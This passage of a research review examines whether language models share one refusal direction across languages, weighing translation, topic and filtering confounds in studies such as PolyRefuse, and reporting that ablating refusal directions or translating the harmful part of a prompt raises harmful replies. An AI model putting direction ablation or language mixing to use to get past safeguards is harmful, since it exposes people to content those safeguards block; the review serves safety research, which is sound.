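The topic component falls from 3 to 0.3, but the refusal component along $u_B$ stays at 1. If that component alone controls refusal in language B, the model still refuses. Adding $r_A$ to a harmless prompt in language B wouldn't cause a refusal, because $r_A$ has no component along $u_B$. Nearly parallel directions are therefore weaker evidence of a shared refusal mechanism than transfer under ablation and addition.

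Transfer shows that the two languages share something that affects refusal, but this could be the topic rather than a refusal component. Suppose the model refuses in language B when the refusal component plus half the topic component is above 1.5. Ablating $r_A$ lowers the harmful prompt's score from 2.5 to 1.15, which stops the refusal even though the two languages' refusal components are unrelated.

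Translated prompts don't always give parallel directions. Ivanova used the same translated requests and the same template in every language, yet the Bashkir and English directions were nearly perpendicular at the layer used for English. Shared topics can align the directions only if the model represents those topics similarly in both languages, and Qwen2.5 14B may not do this for Bashkir and English. The high cosines in other languages therefore do reflect something about the model, but possibly how it represents translated text in general rather than refusal specifically.

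### What the languages in PolyRefuse share

Wang and colleagues used the same English source prompts, template tokens, filtering rule and judge for all 14 languages in PolyRefuse. Each of these choices could make the languages look more alike, but only some could explain the transfer.

**English-origin topics.** The harmful test prompts resemble the training prompts in topic, so topic could explain both the high cosine similarities and some of the transfer. Topic could explain the near-complete loss of refusals only if it were a major cause of refusal in every language. The languages would then still share a mechanism, but the direction would not be a pure refusal signal.

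Better translation doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect translation preserves the prompt's topic. In Upadhyaya and Sikdar's multilingual dataset, for example, human reviewers agreed with about 97% of the translations they checked.

Poor translation could also mix English into another language's direction. Wang and colleagues translated the harmful test prompts back into English and scored them against the originals for word overlap and similarity of meaning, both out of 100. Thai scored 21 for overlap and 82 for meaning, while Yoruba scored 31 and 72. Yoruba may have scored higher on overlap despite its lower score for meaning because the translator left some English words in place. If it left more English in the harmful prompts than in the harmless ones, for example by keeping technical terms like "malware", the Yoruba direction would include some of the English offset. Wang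 and colleagues don't report scores for the harmless prompts, so we can't compare the two sets.

Meaning lost in translation probably has only a small effect on the extracted direction. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used a language model to audit translations of 296 harmful requests. In Igbo, 74.0% of the translations fully preserved both meaning and harmful intent, and 93.6% preserved the intent. If the other 6.4% of harmful prompts become harmless, the harm component shrinks by about 6.4%, which is too little to ruin a direction. These translations came from language models, so the figures may not apply to PolyRefuse, which used Google Translate.

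Identical template tokens can't make two directions parallel by themselves, because their own contribution cancels. Unrelated directions do have higher cosines at these positions, but not high enough to explain the transfer. In Llama-3.1 8B, the typical squared cosine between unrelated directions is about 0.1, so ablating one would remove only about a tenth of a component along the other.

Removing prompts the model doesn't refuse favours the clearest cases in each language, which may make the directions more similar. But the test prompts were apparently unfiltered, since Llama answered most of them in Yoruba before any intervention, so this filter can't explain why ablation works on them.

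The filter may have introduced a language confound in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues recognised Llama's refusals of Yoruba prompts by the token "I", the same as in English, whereas Gemma's refusals began with the Yoruba words "Mi" and "Emi", so Llama was probably refusing in English. If so, the filter kept harmful prompts that Llama was about to answer in English, but didn't select harmless prompts in a similar way. The Yoruba direction could then contain a component for English output even though all the prompts were in Yoruba. The German, Chinese and Thai directions don't have this problem, because Llama's refusals in those languages began with words in the same language.

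Translating responses into English before judging them can't explain the high cosines, because judging doesn't affect the activations. It could exaggerate the effect of ablation if ablation damaged the model's Thai and the judge counted the resulting nonsense as compliance. The addition results are much harder to explain this way, because the judge would have to mistake nonsense for refusals.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) checks whether the judging language affects its results by scoring replies in the original language and again after translation into English. The differences it found between languages remained after translation. The PolyRefuse replies could go through the same check.

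### Which part of the prompt is translated

Translating a whole prompt changes the language of both the instruction and the harmful content. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) separated the two by dividing each harmful prompt into a request, such as "Write a script", and an operation, the harmful thing the script should do. They then translated either the request or the operation into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English.

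The study covers 190 harmful prompts and measures replies, not activations. The table gives the refusal rate when only the request was translated minus the rate when only the operation was translated, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Refusal rate, all English | Spanish difference | Chinese difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
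| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

Most of the estimates are positive, meaning the models refused less often when the harmful part was in another language. But only the Spanish difference for Mistral remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Zhou and colleagues added that model after seeing the first results. GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly everything, so its refusal rates could not differ much.

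The operation was also longer than the request, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese compared with 6.1. Translating the operation therefore put more of the prompt into another language, and the amount of translated text could explain the result just as well as the operation's role could. Prompt selection also matters, because quality checks removed all the copyright prompts and most of the chemical and biological ones.

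To separate refusals from misunderstandings, Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to recover the request and the operation from each mixed-language prompt. It recovered both from 70.4% of the prompts. Among pairs where it succeeded on both versions, the difference was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause in Gemini.

A prompt may not have a single language. If a translator leaves technical terms in English, the harmful content is in a different language from the rest of the prompt. Researchers could extract separate refusal directions from prompts with only the request translated and prompts with only the operation translated, keeping the amount of translated text the same. No published study seems to have done this.

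### Prompts written in each language

Prompts that people write in their own language avoid translation artefacts. Zhang and colleagues defend translated data by arguing that native data would introduce other confounds. Their concern is reasonable, because native prompts in Thai and German will differ in topic and severity, so a difference between the two directions might come from the prompts. But these differences also make native data a harder test, and a direction that transfers despite them is better evidence of a shared mechanism.

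*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil et al., 2026) is the closest test so far. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote them to fit local culture and usage. For each version, the researchers subtracted the average activation on safe prompts in the same language and compared the result with the English refusal direction.

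In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the cosines with English at layer 16 were almost all between −0.15 and 0.15. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46 for both versions. Oppong and colleagues take the low values as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm. However, the models hardly ever refuse in these languages, assigning an average probability of about 1% to a standard refusal. So the extracted vectors probably contain little refusal signal, as with Bashkir. The researchers also didn't test ablating or adding the vectors, so their results don't rule out a shared mechanism that these prompts fail to activate.

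The comparison between the two versions is more informative about translation. Local rewriting changed the cosine with English by at most about 0.10, so awkward translated wording doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low values. The two versions' vectors had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 with each other, partly because the prompts express the same harms and both vectors subtract the same safe average.

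Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, provide behavioural evidence from prompts that are not translations of each other. Language models wrote the prompts separately in 12 European languages, though from categories, styles and examples that the researchers had translated from Polish. The researchers tested two Llama models from which other people had removed a refusal direction, alongside the standard versions. The table gives the share of 1,400 harmful prompts per language that led to harmful replies:

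| Language | 8B, standard | 8B, direction removed | 70B, standard | 70B, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 74.7% | 3.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.4% | 49.8% |
| Polish | 2.3% | 79.0% | 3.3% | 88.9% |
| Latvian | 34.6% | 53.9% | 5.6% | 57.3% |

Harmful replies increased in all 12 languages, so the effect doesn't depend on testing with translated copies of English prompts. The effect varied widely between languages, and German had the smallest value after removal in both models despite being a high-resource language. Differences between the prompts in each language might explain some of this variation. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested models from which others had removed the directions, and they don't state which language the extraction prompts were in or what else had changed in the models.

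### Different topics and matched pairs

Another test would use different topics in each language, such as fraud in English and harassment in Thai. This removes the topic overlap between languages, but it can hide a shared refusal mechanism if the harmful and harmless prompts within each language aren't matched by topic. For example, if both directions contain the same refusal component $u$, and each also contains a topic component three times as long as $u$ along its own perpendicular axis, the cosine between the directions is only $1/10$. Ablating one direction then leaves 90% of the refusal component in the other language.

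To test whether languages share a refusal component, researchers therefore need harmful and harmless prompts that match on topic within each language, and topics that differ across languages. If matching reduces each topic component to 0.5, a shared refusal component gives a cosine of $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and ablation leaves only 20% of that component. If the refusal components are unrelated, the cosine is zero and ablation leaves all of the target language's component.

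Bonás and colleagues come close to the first half of this design. They extracted a direction from 35 scenarios in five languages and tested it on 40 different scenarios in Arabic, which they had not used for extraction or tuning. Harmful tool calls by Llama-3.1 8B fell by about 22 percentage points. Directions extracted from single languages had pairwise cosines of 0.41 to 0.95, and transfer was broadly stronger between languages whose directions were more similar. However, the scenarios all came from one translated benchmark and shared themes such as discrimination and deception. Measuring harmful tool calls can also give different results from measuring refusals in the reply's text.

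Ifebi and colleagues used the same matched pairs in every language. They replaced harmful phrases in AdvBench prompts with benign ones, such as "inciting violence or harm" with "encouraging peace and support", and human reviewers checked that each pair kept the same sentence structure and length. They then translated the pairs with Google Translate. In French, the harmful phrase became "inciting violence or violence", so pairs that match in English may match less well after translation. Any remaining contrast within the pairs, such as violence versus peace, also appears in every language.

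Wang and colleagues computed another useful contrast, between harmful prompts that the model answered and ones it refused in the same language. Because all the prompts are harmful and come from the same pool, this should remove much of the difference in topic. Moving the activations of answered German prompts towards those of refused ones made Llama and Gemma refuse all of them. But Gemma answered only 1.4% of the German test prompts, or about eight, so the estimate may be very noisy. Wang and colleagues also don't report whether these vectors are parallel across languages or transfer between them.

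### A null distribution for translated prompts

Random vectors are too weak a baseline for cosines between directions from different languages, because they don't reflect the content that translations of the same prompts share. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, for example, the random vector's cosines with other directions were all within 0.05 of zero.

Shuffling the labels would give a fairer null distribution. Researchers would randomly divide the prompts into two groups, each half harmful and half harmless, and use the same division in English and Thai. They would then compute the cosine between the two resulting directions, and repeat this for many random divisions. If these cosines are close to the one from the real labels, the real directions are parallel mainly because the model represents translated sentences similarly.

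Random splits produce short, noisy vectors, which lowers their cosines and makes the real direction look more unusual than it is. A second baseline should therefore use the earlier contrast between cooking and sport questions, translated into the same languages. If refusal is unusually language-agnostic, its directions should be more parallel across languages than the cooking–sport directions.

In a related check, Joad and colleagues grouped their 11 refusal directions by similarity to see whether those from the same dataset ended up together. For languages, researchers could extract directions for several topics in each of several languages and see whether they group by topic, by language or neither. PolyRefuse already contains the translations needed for the random divisions, but no published study seems to have run that test. There also seems to be no published study that tests refusal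 directions using native prompts, different topics and matched pairs together.
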